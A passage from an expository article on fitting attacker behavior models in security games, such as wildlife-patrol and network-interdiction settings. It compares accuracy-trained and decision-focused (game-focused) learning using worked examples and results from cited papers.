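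A small example with SUQR shows how an accurate model can give a bad commitment. A ranger patrols a waterhole with probability p and a ridge with probability 1 − p. The defender loses 10 from a successful attack at the waterhole, 5 from one at the ridge, and nothing from an attack that meets the ranger. For years the ranger has split the time evenly, and 73% of attacks have been at the waterhole.

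With equal coverage, the weight w that measures deterrence cancels out of the SUQR formula, so every value of w fits the records equally well. The records show that the waterhole is more attractive, but not how poachers would react to a change in patrols. Suppose the true weight is −10, close to the −9.85 that Nguyen and colleagues estimated from their web game. The table shows what happens to defenders who assume different weights.

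| Assumed w | Predicted share of attacks at the waterhole under the even split | Recommended p | Promised loss | Realized loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 (true) | 73% | 0.62 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| −2 | 73% | 0.79 | 3.10 | 3.93 |
| +3 | 73% | 1.00 | 0.09 | 5.00 |

The even split loses 4.33. The defender who assumes −2 does better, but by less than its model predicts. The defender who assumes +3 expects the ranger to attract poachers, so it stations the ranger permanently at the waterhole and predicts almost no losses. This is the lowest predicted loss of the three models, and it comes from the least accurate one. In reality, nearly all the poachers go to the unguarded ridge, and the plan does worse than the even split.

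A positive weight can arise in practice, absurd as it may seem. In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015) had people play an online poaching game in which nine rangers guarded a park of 25 cells, using a maximin strategy in the first round. SUQR models fitted to that round had coverage weights of +2.88 on one map and +1.44 on another, although players had avoided the most heavily guarded cells. Kar and colleagues proved that whenever this weight is positive, the defender's best plan under the model is to guard the same places all the time.

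Kar and colleagues did not deploy such a plan. Instead, they added a curve for how people perceive probabilities, which made the weight negative as expected. The revised model still did badly in its first test, in round two. On one map, the defender's average payoff was −5.26, compared with −0.18 for maximin. They attribute this to the narrow range of choices that players had seen in the first round, not to the number of attacks. The model did better in rounds four and five, by which time players had faced many more levels of coverage. But the number of attacks in the data had also grown, so the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

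In the ranger example, a small change in the patrol schedule can distinguish the three models. If the ranger spends 60% of the time at the waterhole for one season, the models predict that 27% of attacks will happen there if w is −10, 65% if it is −2, and 83% if it is +3. Thirty attacks under this schedule would usually be enough to tell the true weight from the other two, while another thousand under the even split would provide no information about w.

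### How many attacks a model needs

The number of attacks needed for accurate prediction depends on how flexible the model is. Sinha and colleagues derived the following results, up to constant factors, for a game with T targets, where δ is the allowed probability of failure.

| Model | Number of attacks sufficient for an error of α |
|---|---|
| SUQR with shared weights for coverage, reward and penalty | (1/α²) · (log(1/δ) + log(T/α)) |
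| SUQR with a separate value for each target | (1/α²) · (log(1/δ) + T log(T/α)) |
| Nonparametric | (1/α²) · (log(1/δ) + T^(T+1)/α^T) |

The nonparametric model assumes only that each target's attractiveness changes smoothly with the coverage. With 10 targets and α = 0.1, the last term in the brackets is about 5 for the first model, 46 for the second and 10²¹ for the third. These are worst-case guarantees, so a model may do well with far less data.

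The nonparametric model did best on the Ugandan records, which covered 655 attacks across 2,423 cells of one square kilometer each. Its error in predicting the number of attacks was 2.15, compared with 2.47 for SUQR with separate target values and 2.9 for ordinary SUQR. On data from Kar and colleagues' game, with about 40 attacks for each of 16 commitments, ordinary SUQR did better than the nonparametric model. Sinha and colleagues suggest that poachers behave in more complicated ways than online players, and that the game data included too few attacks for a flexible model.

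Collecting more of the same data improves accuracy slowly. They estimated that two more years of records from the Ugandan park would reduce the error on a simpler task, predicting whether a cell is attacked, from 1.8 to 1.64. All of these results concern accuracy on commitments drawn from P, and adding more attacks to the table does not guarantee accuracy on a commitment that P never produces.

### When three commitments are enough

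A leader who assumes a particular form for the response function can do much better. *Three Strategies to Success* (Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues, 2016) proves that the responses to only three commitments can be enough to predict the response to every other commitment, even if all three are poor.

They assume that attackers choose targets at random, as in SUQR, and that the attractiveness of target i is a linear function of its coverage xᵢ. Its score is wᵢxᵢ + vᵢ, where the weight wᵢ and value vᵢ are specific to that target. The logarithm of the ratio between two targets' attack probabilities is the difference between their scores, which gives a linear equation in the unknown weights and values.

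With n targets there are 2n − 1 unknowns, because only differences between the values matter. Each commitment gives n − 1 equations, so two commitments fall one equation short and three are enough. If all targets share the same weight, as in the ranger example, two commitments are usually enough.

The three commitments must differ enough that small errors in the observed attack rates do not matter, so every target's coverage must differ by at least ν between any two of them. A second condition, measured by a quantity κ, excludes cases in which the third commitment adds nothing new, such as when it is the average of the other two. The number of attacks needed for each commitment grows in proportion to 1/(ηνκ)², where η is the allowed error in the targets' scores.

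This form of accuracy holds at every commitment, not just on average over P, so it also holds at the one the optimizer chooses. If the defender's payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and η is at most 1/4, the model's predicted value for any commitment is off by at most 4η, and the regret of the chosen commitment is at most 8η. The defender no longer needs data near the best commitment.

Haghtalab and colleagues tested the theorem on simulated attackers with 8 to 16 targets. With more than 2,000 attacks under each of three well-separated commitments, the error in any target's attack probability was about 0.02 or less. For 8 targets, choosing the commitments at random instead cut the average of νκ from 0.498 to 0.045. By the theorem's formula, that drop would multiply the number of attacks needed by about 120.

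They then used data from human players, with five commitments for each game and 30 to 50 attacks per commitment. For each game they fitted one model to the three most different commitments and another to the three most similar, and compared how well each predicted attacks across all five. The model fitted to the more varied commitments predicted better in 19 of 22 games in one data set and 7 of 8 in another. This is better evidence for variety than the doubling in the network games because it repeats the comparison over 30 games with the same kind of model, but it doesn't measure the defender's payoff.

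The result depends on the follower's behavior being noisy. A perfectly rational attacker reveals only its favorite target under each commitment, so to learn about the others, the leader must find coverage that makes each of them the favorite. A noisy attacker chooses each target some of the time, and the frequencies show how much it values each one. *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea beyond security games. If the leader has m actions and the follower obeys a quantal response model with a known λ, m suitably different commitments are enough to recover everything about the follower's payoffs that affects its behavior, provided the leader can observe the exact response probabilities. If the leader sees only sampled responses, it has to repeat each commitment, but the total still grows far more slowly than in the worst case for a perfectly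 rational follower.

All of this depends on the assumed form being right. If deterrence is weak at low coverage and strong at high coverage, a straight line fitted to three low levels will give the leader wrong predictions for high ones. Kar and colleagues found this pattern in their players, who gave too little weight to low and moderate probabilities of capture and too much to high ones.

Learning without assuming the linear form takes much more data. Haghtalab and colleagues' result for any smooth function requires some commitments to have exactly the same coverage at certain targets, which is unlikely in past patrols. For a function whose slope is at most 1 and an allowed error of 0.1, their construction uses 241 commitments. The leader must either collect data near the commitments it might choose, assume a form and extrapolate, or do both.

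### The cost of varying commitments

Trying new commitments takes longer and risks more in a park than in an online game. Kar and colleagues point out that a round of patrols lasts weeks or months, and that a bad one can let poachers kill animals that the population cannot replace. Rangers may also stop trusting the software after heavy losses. The learning may have to start again when the park changes, for example after the construction of an oil refinery or the reintroduction of rhinos. In their experiment, the revised SUQR model took all five rounds to make up for its early losses on one map, and two other variants of SUQR had not done so on either map by the end.

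A defender can vary the commitment without deploying bad ones. The theorem of Haghtalab and colleagues applies to any three commitments that are different enough, including ones that look good on current evidence. In the ranger example, the season at 60% would have reduced the defender's loss from 4.33 to 3.27 while revealing the deterrence weight. The defender could not have known this in advance, but a moderate change limits the damage if the guess is wrong.

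A leader can also choose commitments partly for what they will reveal. In *Active Inverse Methods in Stackelberg Games with Bounded Rationality*, Chen, Lei and colleagues (2025) describe two such leaders. The first picks the action it expects to narrow down the follower's unknown parameters most, and the second weighs this information against its own payoff. In their simulations, the second leader approached the best commitment faster than one that never explored. The simulated followers behaved exactly as the model assumed, so the results do not cover a leader whose model has the wrong form.

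Field records also often omit the commitments. Rangers log where they went each day but not the probabilities used to choose those patrols, so someone has to decide which patrols belong to the same commitment, for instance by treating a whole winter as one. Haghtalab and colleagues suggest dividing the records into a few such periods with many attacks in each. But their simulations used about 6,000 attacks in total, which would take six years to collect even where rangers find a thousand snares a year.

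## Training the behavior model for the leader's payoff

A leader whose accurate model leads to bad commitments can collect more varied data or train the model for a different goal. Decision-focused learning changes the goal. At each step of training, a program works out which commitment is best under the current model, estimates its payoff, and adjusts the model to raise that estimate. Perrault and colleagues applied this method to security games, calling it game-focused learning, and compared it with two-stage learning on simulated attackers and records of human play.

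### A large error that does no harm

Their first example has three targets and one guard. The defender loses 1 if an attack on any target succeeds. A perfectly rational attacker values the targets at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The defender's best plan is to split the guard's time evenly between the first two. The attacker then expects 0.2 from every target and, by the usual tie-breaking convention, attacks one that the guard covers half the time, so the defender's expected loss is 0.5.

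The table shows the outcomes for defenders with two different wrong estimates. Perrault and colleagues write the more accurate estimate as (0.4 − ε, 0.4 − ε, 0.2 + 2ε), and the last row uses ε = 0.02.

| Estimated values | Largest error | Coverage chosen | Realized loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.40, 0.20 (true) | 0 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.20 | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.38, 0.38, 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.44, 0.44, 0.12 | 0.56 |

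The crude estimate's errors are five times as large, but they are all in the opposite direction. Overrating the first two targets changes nothing because the guard already spends all the time there, whereas overrating the third moves the guard to a target that didn't need one.

The crude estimate is also lucky, because its coverage leaves the attacker indifferent between all three targets, and a small change in the true values could make the defender's loss much larger. If the true values were 0.39, 0.39 and 0.22, the attacker would go to the unguarded third target and the defender would lose 1. With the coverage in the last row, the defender would still lose only 0.56. The example proves that the more accurate model can give the worse plan, but a defender who didn't know the true values would have no reason to prefer the crude one.

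### Which direction of error hurts

Two theorems show how much two equally accurate models can differ. Both concern a game with two targets, one guard and a perfectly rational attacker. The attacker's values for the targets, z₀ and z₁, add up to 1, and z₀ is the larger. The defender's estimate of these values has a mean squared error of ε², so it is either (z₀ + ε, z₁ − ε) or (z₀ − ε, z₁ + ε). A two-stage learner that minimizes squared error does not distinguish between them.

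In this game, the defender's best plan under the model is to give each target coverage equal to its estimated value. The target the defender underrates therefore gets too little coverage, and the attacker always goes there.

**Theorem 1 (equal stakes).** If the defender loses 1 at either target, the loss is z₀ + ε after overrating the more valuable target and z₁ + ε after underrating it. The ratio of the larger loss to the smaller one is (z₀ + ε)/(z₁ + ε).

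**Theorem 2 (zero-sum).** If the defender loses exactly what the attacker gains, the loss is (z₀ + ε)z₁ after overrating the more valuable target and (z₁ + ε)z₀ after underrating it. Underrating it is now the worse mistake, and the ratio of the worse loss to the better one is (z₁ + ε)z₀ / ((z₀ + ε)z₁). (The original prints this ratio the other way up.)

Both theorems require ε to be at most z₁, so that the estimates stay between 0 and 1, and the first also requires it to be at most z₀ − z₁. Here are the losses for true values of 0.7 and 0.3 and an error of 0.1:

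| Estimated values | Target attacked | Loss with equal stakes | Loss in the zero-sum game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 (true) | Either (a tie) | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | Less valuable | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | More valuable | 0.40 | 0.28 |

With equal stakes, the defender only cares about how well the guard covers the attacked target. The more valuable target has more coverage, so the defender prefers an attack there and draws it by underrating that target. In the zero-sum game, the defender loses more than twice as much from a successful attack on the more valuable target as from one on the other. This larger loss outweighs the better coverage, so the defender prefers to draw the attack to the less valuable target.

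Perrault and colleagues infer from the two theorems that the gap between the best and worst models of a given accuracy closes as the error shrinks. This is true of the zero-sum game, where the gap is ε(z₀ − z₁), but with equal stakes the gap is z₀ − z₁ whatever the value of ε. Reducing the error from 0.1 to 0.01 would leave the losses at 0.71 and 0.31, because overrating the more valuable target by any amount makes the defender's loss jump.

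A third theorem extends the zero-sum result to quantal response attackers. The defender's regret can be as high as α(1 − ε)ε, for any α between 0 and 1, provided that

λ ≥ (2 / ((1 − α)ε)) · log(1 / ((1 − α)ε))

With ε at 0.1 and α at 0.5, regret can reach 0.045 if λ is at least 120. The λ fitted to players of the airport web game was 0.76 with rewards of up to 10, which corresponds to about 7.6 on this scale. For errors of that size, the theorem therefore covers attackers who are far more consistent than the players of that game were.

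### The training loop

The algorithm is for a defender who has records from some sets of targets and must protect others. In a park, the records might come from the small areas that rangers have patrolled, while the new plan must cover the whole park. Each training game consists of a set of targets with their features, the coverage at the time, the recorded attacks, and the defender's payoffs.

The behavior model is SUQR, with a neural network that computes each target's value from its features. Perrault and colleagues estimate the coverage weight w beforehand and treat it as known, which requires records of the same targets under different coverage. For each training game, the program then does the following:

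1. It runs the network on the targets' features to get the predicted attack function q̂.
2. It solves for the coverage x̂ that has the highest promised value under q̂.
3. It estimates the realized value of x̂ from the attacks recorded in that game.
4. It adjusts the network's parameters θ in the direction that would increase this estimate.

Two-stage learning compares q̂ with the recorded attacks right after step 1 and solves for the coverage only after training. Game-focused learning runs the solver in every training step. Because step 3 estimates the realized value, overestimating the leader's payoff does not improve the training objective.

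The direction in step 4 is a gradient, which the chain rule splits into three factors:

∂U/∂θ = (∂U/∂x̂) · (∂x̂/∂q̂) · (∂q̂/∂θ)

The last factor is routine to compute for any neural network. The other two required new methods, because the records don't include what x̂ would have earned and the solver's answer has no simple formula.

### Estimating the payoff of a plan that nobody tried

Earlier work on decision-focused learning assumed that the data reveal the payoff of every possible decision. A company that stocks too few umbrellas can use rainfall records to work out what a larger order would have earned. A park service can't do the same with patrols, because poachers would have gone elsewhere under a different plan. The records of a training game usually show attacks under only one coverage, p.

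SUQR makes the estimate possible because it separates the effect of coverage from the value of the target. If a share fᵢ of the attacks fell on target i, its estimated value is

v̂ᵢ = log fᵢ − w pᵢ

and the SUQR formula then gives the predicted share of attacks on it under any other coverage.

In the previous section's ranger example, 73% of attacks were at the waterhole when the ranger split the time evenly between waterhole and ridge. The logarithm of 73/27 is about 1, so the waterhole's value is 1 point higher than the ridge's. If w is −10 and the ranger spends 60% of the time at the waterhole, the difference in coverage lowers the waterhole's score by 2 points relative to the ridge's. The waterhole is then 1 point behind and receives 27% of the attacks, and the defender's expected loss is 3.27.

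Like Haghtalab and colleagues' method, this works only if the attacker's choices are somewhat random. The defender also needs enough recorded attacks, because a target with none has no finite estimate. With eight targets and five recorded attacks, at least three targets lack a finite estimate.

### Differentiating through the solver

The middle factor, ∂x̂/∂q̂, describes how the recommended coverage shifts when the prediction changes slightly. The ranger example needs only one number for the coverage, p, and one for the prediction, d, which is how much more attractive the model considers the waterhole. Write L(p, d) for the loss that the model predicts. At the best p the slope of L is zero, and when d changes, p has to move just enough to keep it at zero. This gives

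dp/dd = −L_pd / L_pp

where L_pp is the curvature of the loss in p, and L_pd is how fast the slope changes with d.

Suppose the model estimates d as 2 when the true value is 1. The commitment chosen against this model is p = 0.65, which loses 3.28 against the true attacker, compared with the best possible 3.24. At that point L_pp is about 127 and L_pd about −3.4, so p rises by 0.027 for each unit of d. The estimated loss against the true attacker rises by 2.69 for each unit of p, and therefore by 0.027 × 2.69 ≈ 0.072 for each unit of d. Because this rate is positive, the training step reduces d, which moves it toward the true value.

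With many targets and a limited number of guards, L_pp becomes a Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives, and the limits on coverage add further equations. Other researchers had worked out how to differentiate the solution when the problem is convex, meaning that it has a single valley. The defender's problem against a noisy attacker is usually nonconvex and can have several valleys.

Perrault and colleagues get around this by using an ordinary solver to find a local minimum, then replacing the loss near it with a quadratic that has the same slope and curvature. They prove in Theorem 4 that, except on a set of cases with measure zero, the minimum moves smoothly as the prediction changes and has the same gradient as the quadratic problem's solution. The ranger calculation illustrates why, since it used only slopes and curvatures at p = 0.65.

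The theorem requires the loss to be twice differentiable. QR and SUQR attackers satisfy this, but an exact best responder doesn't. The result also holds only locally. If a change in the prediction makes a distant local minimum better than the current one, the recommended coverage jumps there, and the gradient can't be used to predict the jump.

### Results with simulated attackers

The simulated attackers followed SUQR with w at −4, and a randomly generated neural network set their target values. The standard setting was:

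- 8 targets with 3 guards, or 24 targets with 9 guards;
- 100 features for each target;
- 50 training games with 5 attacks each, and 50 test games;
- 28 trials for each combination of settings.

Perrault and colleagues compared game-focused learning with plain two-stage learning and with a version of two-stage learning tuned for small data sets. The tuned version randomly switched off parts of the network during training and stopped training when performance on validation data no longer improved. Every method received the true value of w. The past coverage in the training games was the best plan against an attacker who values all targets equally. That plan also served as a baseline, and it averaged −2.5 with 8 targets and −4.2 with 24, on a scale where the worst possible attack scores −10.

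Game-focused learning gave the leader a higher payoff than both other methods in most settings, but its advantage over the tuned two-stage method disappeared as the number of attacks per game grew. With 8 targets, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods were equally good) was below 10⁻¹⁴ at 2 attacks, 0.018 at 10, 0.22 at 12 and 0.87 at 14. With 24 targets, the difference was significant at the 5% level up to 10 attacks and had disappeared by 14.

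When targets had few features, the tuned two-stage method did better. With 8 targets, the two methods were about equal at 50 features. Game-focused learning also wasn't reliably better when there were few training games. With 24 targets, it was clearly better at 50 and 100 games, but not significantly different at 10 or 25. Perrault and colleagues say they chose the settings to illustrate the differences between the methods, so the results don't show how often game-focused learning would do better in general.

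### Results on human data

The human data came from experiments in which Nguyen and colleagues had people choose targets in an online game. Of the 88 games, 44 had 8 targets and 3 guards, and 44 had 24 targets and 9 guards. Each game had 30 to 45 recorded attacks. The only features were the two sides' rewards and penalties at each target. The coverage weight, −8.23, came from a version of SUQR that Nguyen and colleagues had fitted with all four payoffs.

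Nobody played against the new plans, so Perrault and colleagues estimated what each plan would have earned. They fitted target values to the recorded attacks in each test game and used SUQR to calculate the payoff. These realized values depend on SUQR and the weight being right, which game-focused learning also assumed during training.

The table gives the largest gains over the tuned two-stage method for which they report a percentage, together with the p-values from their appendix.

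| Setting | Gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 8 targets, 5 attacks per training game | 28% | 0.07 |
| 8 targets, 20 training games | 33% | 0.038 |
| 24 targets, 1 attack per training game | 66% | 0.062 |

They don't state what these are percentages of, but it is probably the improvement over the baseline plan. The highest percentage is for 24 targets and two training games, which they attribute to two-stage learning barely beating the baseline there, so a large percentage can correspond to a small difference in payoff.

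The evidence is much stronger for 24 targets than for 8. Across the different numbers of attacks and training games, 9 of the 11 comparisons with 24 targets were significant at the 5% level. With 8 targets, only 2 of 11 were, and in one of those 2, with 5 training games, two-stage learning did better. The comparisons reuse the same 44 games, so they are not independent.

Unlike in the simulations, two-stage learning did not catch up as the data grew, even at 30 attacks per game. Perrault and colleagues attribute this to behavior that no function of the four payoffs could reproduce. Players may have responded to a target's position on the screen, for example, or changed their choices as they gained experience. A model that can't reproduce all of the behavior will make errors however much data it is trained on, and the training objective still affects where those errors fall.

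### Why the less accurate model earned more

Perrault and colleagues tested three possible explanations for the higher payoffs.

They concluded that game-focused learning does not simply predict better. Two-stage learning minimizes cross-entropy, a measure of prediction error. On the human data, game-focused learning's cross-entropy on the test games was 2–20% higher than that of the tuned two-stage method, even where its payoff was much higher.

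They next considered whether game-focused learning handles uncertainty about the attacker better. A leader who is unsure which of several attackers it faces should choose a plan that does well on average against all of them, and training on payoffs might produce a single prediction that leads to such a plan. If so, game-focused learning should have the greatest advantage where two-stage learning predicts badly. In simulations with 24 targets and 100 training games, its advantage was instead larger when the two-stage model predicted well, as measured by low cross-entropy.

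This test is less conclusive than it seems, because cross-entropy depends on the attacker as well as on the model. If an attacker chooses among 24 targets with equal probability, even a perfect model has a cross-entropy of log 24, or about 3.2. If the attacker has strong preferences, a model can have a much lower cross-entropy. In the same simulations, game-focused learning had a larger advantage when the attacker's values were less even, as the theorems suggest. Low cross-entropy may therefore have reflected uneven values rather than low uncertainty.

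The evidence supported their last explanation, that game-focused learning makes smaller errors on the targets that matter. They plotted the error in each target's predicted attack probability against how much the target contributed to the defender's expected payoff. Game-focused learning made smaller errors at targets that contributed more, while two-stage learning's errors were about the same regardless of contribution. The three-target example has the same pattern, since the crude estimate's error is largest on the target that the best plan leaves unguarded.

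### Scaling up to networks

In network security games, Ford and colleagues found only a weak link between accuracy and payoff. Training for payoff should be especially useful there, but it is much slower because the defender has to choose coverage for every edge of the graph, and the number of possible paths can grow exponentially with the graph's size.

Wang, Perrault and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Models*, avoided listing the paths by modeling the attacker's choice at each node. The probability of moving from node u to node v is proportional to

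exp(−ω x_uv − η y_v + Φ(v))

where x_uv is the coverage of the edge between them, y_v is the risk that lies beyond v, and Φ(v) is the attractiveness of v. A graph convolutional network, which combines the features of a node with those of its neighbors, computes Φ. The probability of a path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and the defender's expected payoff follows from the standard formula for a random walk that ends at a target or in capture.

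Computing the gradient through the solver is the slow part. The program has to compute second derivatives for every pair of edges and then invert a matrix. Doubling the number of edges quadruples the number of second derivatives and can make the inversion take up to eight times as long. Wang and colleagues reduced the computing time by choosing a random block of edges at each training step, holding coverage fixed on the others, and differentiating only through the block. They proved a bound on the resulting error in the gradient, which is tighter when the edges in the block interact little with those outside it.

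They also added the two-stage loss to the training objective to help training escape poor local optima. The weight on this loss shrinks by 5% after every pass through the data, falling to about 8% of its starting value after 50 passes and 0.6% after 100. Training therefore begins close to two-stage learning and ends close to pure game-focused learning.

They tested the methods on two kinds of random graph, one with clusters of closely linked nodes and one resembling a road network. Each graph had five possible starting points, five targets and two checkpoints to place. They ran 50 trials per setting, each with 35 graphs for training, 5 for validation and 10 for testing, and simulated 100 attacks on each graph. The simulated attackers ignored the risk beyond the next node (η = 0).

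The full method had lower average regret than two-stage learning at every graph size, and all the differences were significant at the 5% level. Its advantage grew as the graphs got larger and the features noisier. Within 48 hours, the original algorithm could handle graphs of up to 40 nodes, and the block version could handle graphs of 80. Using blocks alone made the plans somewhat worse than the original algorithm's, but adding the two-stage loss made up for this.

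All of these attackers were simulated, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method would have done better against Ford and colleagues' human players. Wang and colleagues also calculated regret using the movement frequencies in the 100 sampled paths, not the rule that generated those paths. They did this to mimic real records, from which nobody can recover the rule.

A later method reduces computation further by simplifying the defender's problem. In *Automatically Learning Compact Quality-aware Surrogates for Optimization Problems*, Wang, Perrault and colleagues (2020) replaced the separate coverage of each edge with a small set of controls, each of which raises or lowers coverage on many edges at once. The method learns which edges to group while training the behavior model. With a tenth as many controls as edges, it trained faster than the block method on simulated network games and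 had lower regret. In one 50-node graph, training concentrated the controls on sets of edges that separate the attacker's starting points from the targets.

The follower can also train for payoff. In *Decision-Focused Learning in Network Interdiction Games*, Hartmann and Naghizadeh (2026) found that an evader trained this way on undefended networks can do worse on defended ones than an evader trained for accuracy. They also found that training on defended networks corrects the problem.

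### Predicting what is at stake

Sometimes the defender knows how attackers behave but not what each target is worth. In *Strategic Decision Focused Learning*, Handina, Diao and colleagues (2026) studied a ranger who has to predict where elephants will be, which the poachers already know. They built one game from the GPS tracks of 15 elephants in Namibia's Etosha National Park and another from passenger numbers at 123 Manhattan subway stations. The simulated attackers always played an exact best response.

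With such attackers, the solver's gradient is valid only until the attacker switches targets. Handina and colleagues therefore alternated between training for payoff and training for accuracy, using the accuracy phases to move the plan across the points where the attacker switches. After each phase, they kept the new model only if it gave a higher payoff on separate data. They also tested training for payoff alone, and training for accuracy with the same payoff check. The table gives averages over five runs.

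| Training method | Elephants: payoff | Elephants: prediction error | Subway: payoff | Subway: prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | −0.831 | 0.110 | −13.61 | 0.409 |
| Accuracy, with payoff check | −0.785 | 0.118 | −13.16 | 0.559 |
| Payoff only | −0.404 | 0.433 | −12.83 | 1.104 |
| Alternating, with payoff check | −0.173 | 0.458 | −12.58 | 0.736 |

In the elephant game, the alternating method cut the defender's loss by 79%, although its prediction error was four times that of the model trained for accuracy. In the subway game it cut the loss by only 8%. Training for payoff alone was unreliable in the elephant game, where its payoff had a standard deviation of 0.48 across the five runs, compared with 0.01 for the alternating method. The payoff check alone brought a small gain in both games. It is also the easiest of these changes to make, because it requires only calculating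 a plan's payoff on past data, without a gradient through the solver.

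## What decision-focused training leaves unsolved

Decision-focused training scores a behavior model by the estimated payoff of the commitments it leads to, so a model does not score higher by predicting too high a payoff. The optimizer's curse remains because the score is also an estimate, and training selects the model with the highest score.

### The training payoff is also an estimate

Smith and Winkler's analysis applies if each setting of the model's parameters is treated as an option. The option's true value is the average realized value of the commitments it leads to, and its estimated value is that average computed from recorded attacks. If the estimates are unbiased, their theorem implies that the selected setting's true value will, on average, be no higher than its estimated value. The selection for overestimates has moved from the choice of commitment to the choice of model. This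 is an inference from how the training works, not a result that Perrault and colleagues report.

Five recorded attacks provide little information about any one game, but Perrault and colleagues usually trained on 50 games at once, so chance errors partly cancel. Adding games does not reduce an error in the assumed response to coverage, because that error is the same in every game.

Decision-focused training does not solve the problem for the ranger who has always split the time evenly between waterhole and ridge. To estimate what another plan would have lost, the training program needs a value for the deterrence weight w. If the ranger assumes the wrong value, the program produces the same misleading loss estimates as two-stage learning, so training for payoff leads to the same bad commitment. Perrault and colleagues' experiments could not reveal this problem because they evaluated the plans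 with the same weight used in training.

Researchers also estimate training payoffs outside games. In *Gen-DFL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) train a model that generates many plausible costs instead of predicting one. They do not know the true distribution of costs, so they fit a second model to the data and use it to calculate the first model's regret.

Most decision-focused methods still produce a single prediction. In *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization*, Tan, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out that the quality of the decision then depends on the gap between that prediction and the true average, and that decision-focused training does not close this gap. Scarce data, missing variables and changing conditions can contribute to it.

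Training for payoff can also make the promised value less reliable. The tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning* (Liu, 2026) shows that when the total cost is linear in the decision, multiplying every predicted cost by the same positive number changes neither the decision nor the training loss. A model could therefore predict double the true costs and still lead to decisions with no regret, but the promised value would be badly wrong. This kind of error is more constrained in a security-game model because the predicted attack probabilities must add up to 1.

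### When the usual prediction target is wrong

Cameron, Hartford and colleagues (2021) found in *The Perils of Learning Before Optimizing* that decision-focused learning can help even without estimation error. In their analysis, both decision-focused and two-stage learning have unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model. The two-stage method, which predicts the average of each unknown quantity, can still fail if the objective multiplies two correlated quantities. Researchers often explain the success of decision-focused learning differently, by saying that every model makes errors and that this training puts them where they do less harm.

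Suppose a park's losses at a site are proportional to the number of elephants times the number of poachers there, and a ranger can fully protect one of two sites. At the river, floods keep poachers out in the wet season, and the elephants leave in the dry season.

| Site | Elephants (wet / dry) | Poachers (wet / dry) | Product of the averages | Average of the products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 10 / 0 | 0 / 10 | 25 | 0 |
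| Hill | 4 / 4 | 4 / 4 | 16 | 16 |

A two-stage model that ignores the season predicts all four averages perfectly and sends the ranger to the river, where there is nothing to protect. The park loses 16 at the hill, when it could have lost nothing.

Cameron and colleagues used the same idea to prove that the ratio of the two-stage method's loss to the decision-focused method's loss can grow without limit as the number of decision variables increases. They also proved that two-stage learning is optimal in this kind of problem if either the objective is linear in the predicted quantities or it multiplies quantities that are independent given the features. Adding the season as a feature would satisfy the second condition here.

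In one simulation, a delivery company must choose one of 20 sites to serve 20 customers, and bad weather can raise both demand and travel times to half of the sites. As the positive correlation between demand and travel time grew, the two-stage method increasingly chose sites in the wrong half. When the correlation was negative, the method overestimated costs but still tended to choose the right site. Decision-focused learning did as well as a simple benchmark that directly averaged the product of demand and travel time. That benchmark also predicts first and optimizes afterward, so a better prediction target would have been enough in this case. The researchers used synthetic data. They found many published applications that multiply predictions in this way, but no public data to test them on.

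This failure is less of a risk for a defender who knows the stakes, because the expected payoff of a given commitment is linear in the attack probabilities. It can still occur if the model averages the preferences of different attackers. Suppose half of the poachers value the waterhole 3 points more than the ridge, the other half value it 3 points less, and w is −10. If the ranger spends 60% of the time at the waterhole, 37% of the attacks happen there, but a model of one poacher with average preferences predicts 12%.

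### When the model has the right form

Two-stage learning can also work better. In *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*, Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020) studied problems in which the total cost is linear in the decision and the average cost depends on observed features. They proved that two-stage regret can shrink much faster as the data grow if the model can represent the true relationship and near-ties between decisions are not too common.

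In the simplest example, a decision maker sees a feature x, spread evenly between −1 and 1, and chooses a number z in the same range. The average cost is x times z, so the best choice is z = −1 when x is positive and z = 1 when x is negative. In the model, the cost per unit of z is x − θ. The true θ is zero, and using another value of θ causes an average regret of θ²/2. With n records and noise of variance σ², the two-stage estimate of θ has variance σ²/n, which gives an expected regret of σ²/(2n).

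The decision-focused method selects a θ whose decisions would have had the lowest cost on the records. All values of θ between two neighboring observations of x lead to the same decisions on those records, so the method cannot distinguish between them. The two-stage method can, because it uses the size of each recorded cost. In simulations with 32 to 2,048 records, ten times as much data cut regret by a factor of about 10 for the two-stage method and about 5 for the decision-focused method.

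In *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion for smooth, nonlinear problems. If the model has the right form, regret shrinks in proportion to 1/n under both methods, but two-stage learning does better in large samples, in the sense that its regret is no more likely than that of decision-focused learning to exceed any given threshold. Near the optimum, regret is roughly a quadratic function of the parameter errors, and maximum likelihood gives the most precise parameter estimates when there is plenty of data.

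The order reverses when the model has the wrong form, because more data brings the two-stage method closer to the best-fitting model of that form and the decision-focused method closer to the one that gives the best decisions. Perrault and colleagues' results roughly match this pattern. Two-stage learning caught up as the data grew when the attackers were simulated, but not when they were people whose behavior the model could not fully reproduce. The large-sample theory does not explain why decision-focused training did better with few simulated attacks.

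A follower who reacts to the leader's decision complicates decision-focused training. Elmachtoub and colleagues assume that the decision does not affect the uncertain quantity, so each record shows what any decision would have cost, and even a wrong model is trained against real costs. The defender's training payoff, however, is estimated using SUQR. If the network is too simple to compute the targets' values from their features, the recorded attacks can still show which plans are better. But if SUQR misrepresents how attackers respond to coverage, the estimated payoffs contain the same mistake. The usual argument for decision-focused learning under a wrong model therefore covers only the first error.

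Liu's June 2026 tutorial also concludes that training on the decision loss can help when the model class is wrong, but learns more slowly when it is correct. Turning predictions into decisions discards information, which focuses a wrong model on what matters for the decision but wastes data that a correct model could use. Most of the statistical guarantees are for linear objectives with known constraints. Nonlinear objectives, uncertain constraints and decisions over several periods remain largely open.

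### Three attempts to make the training less fragile

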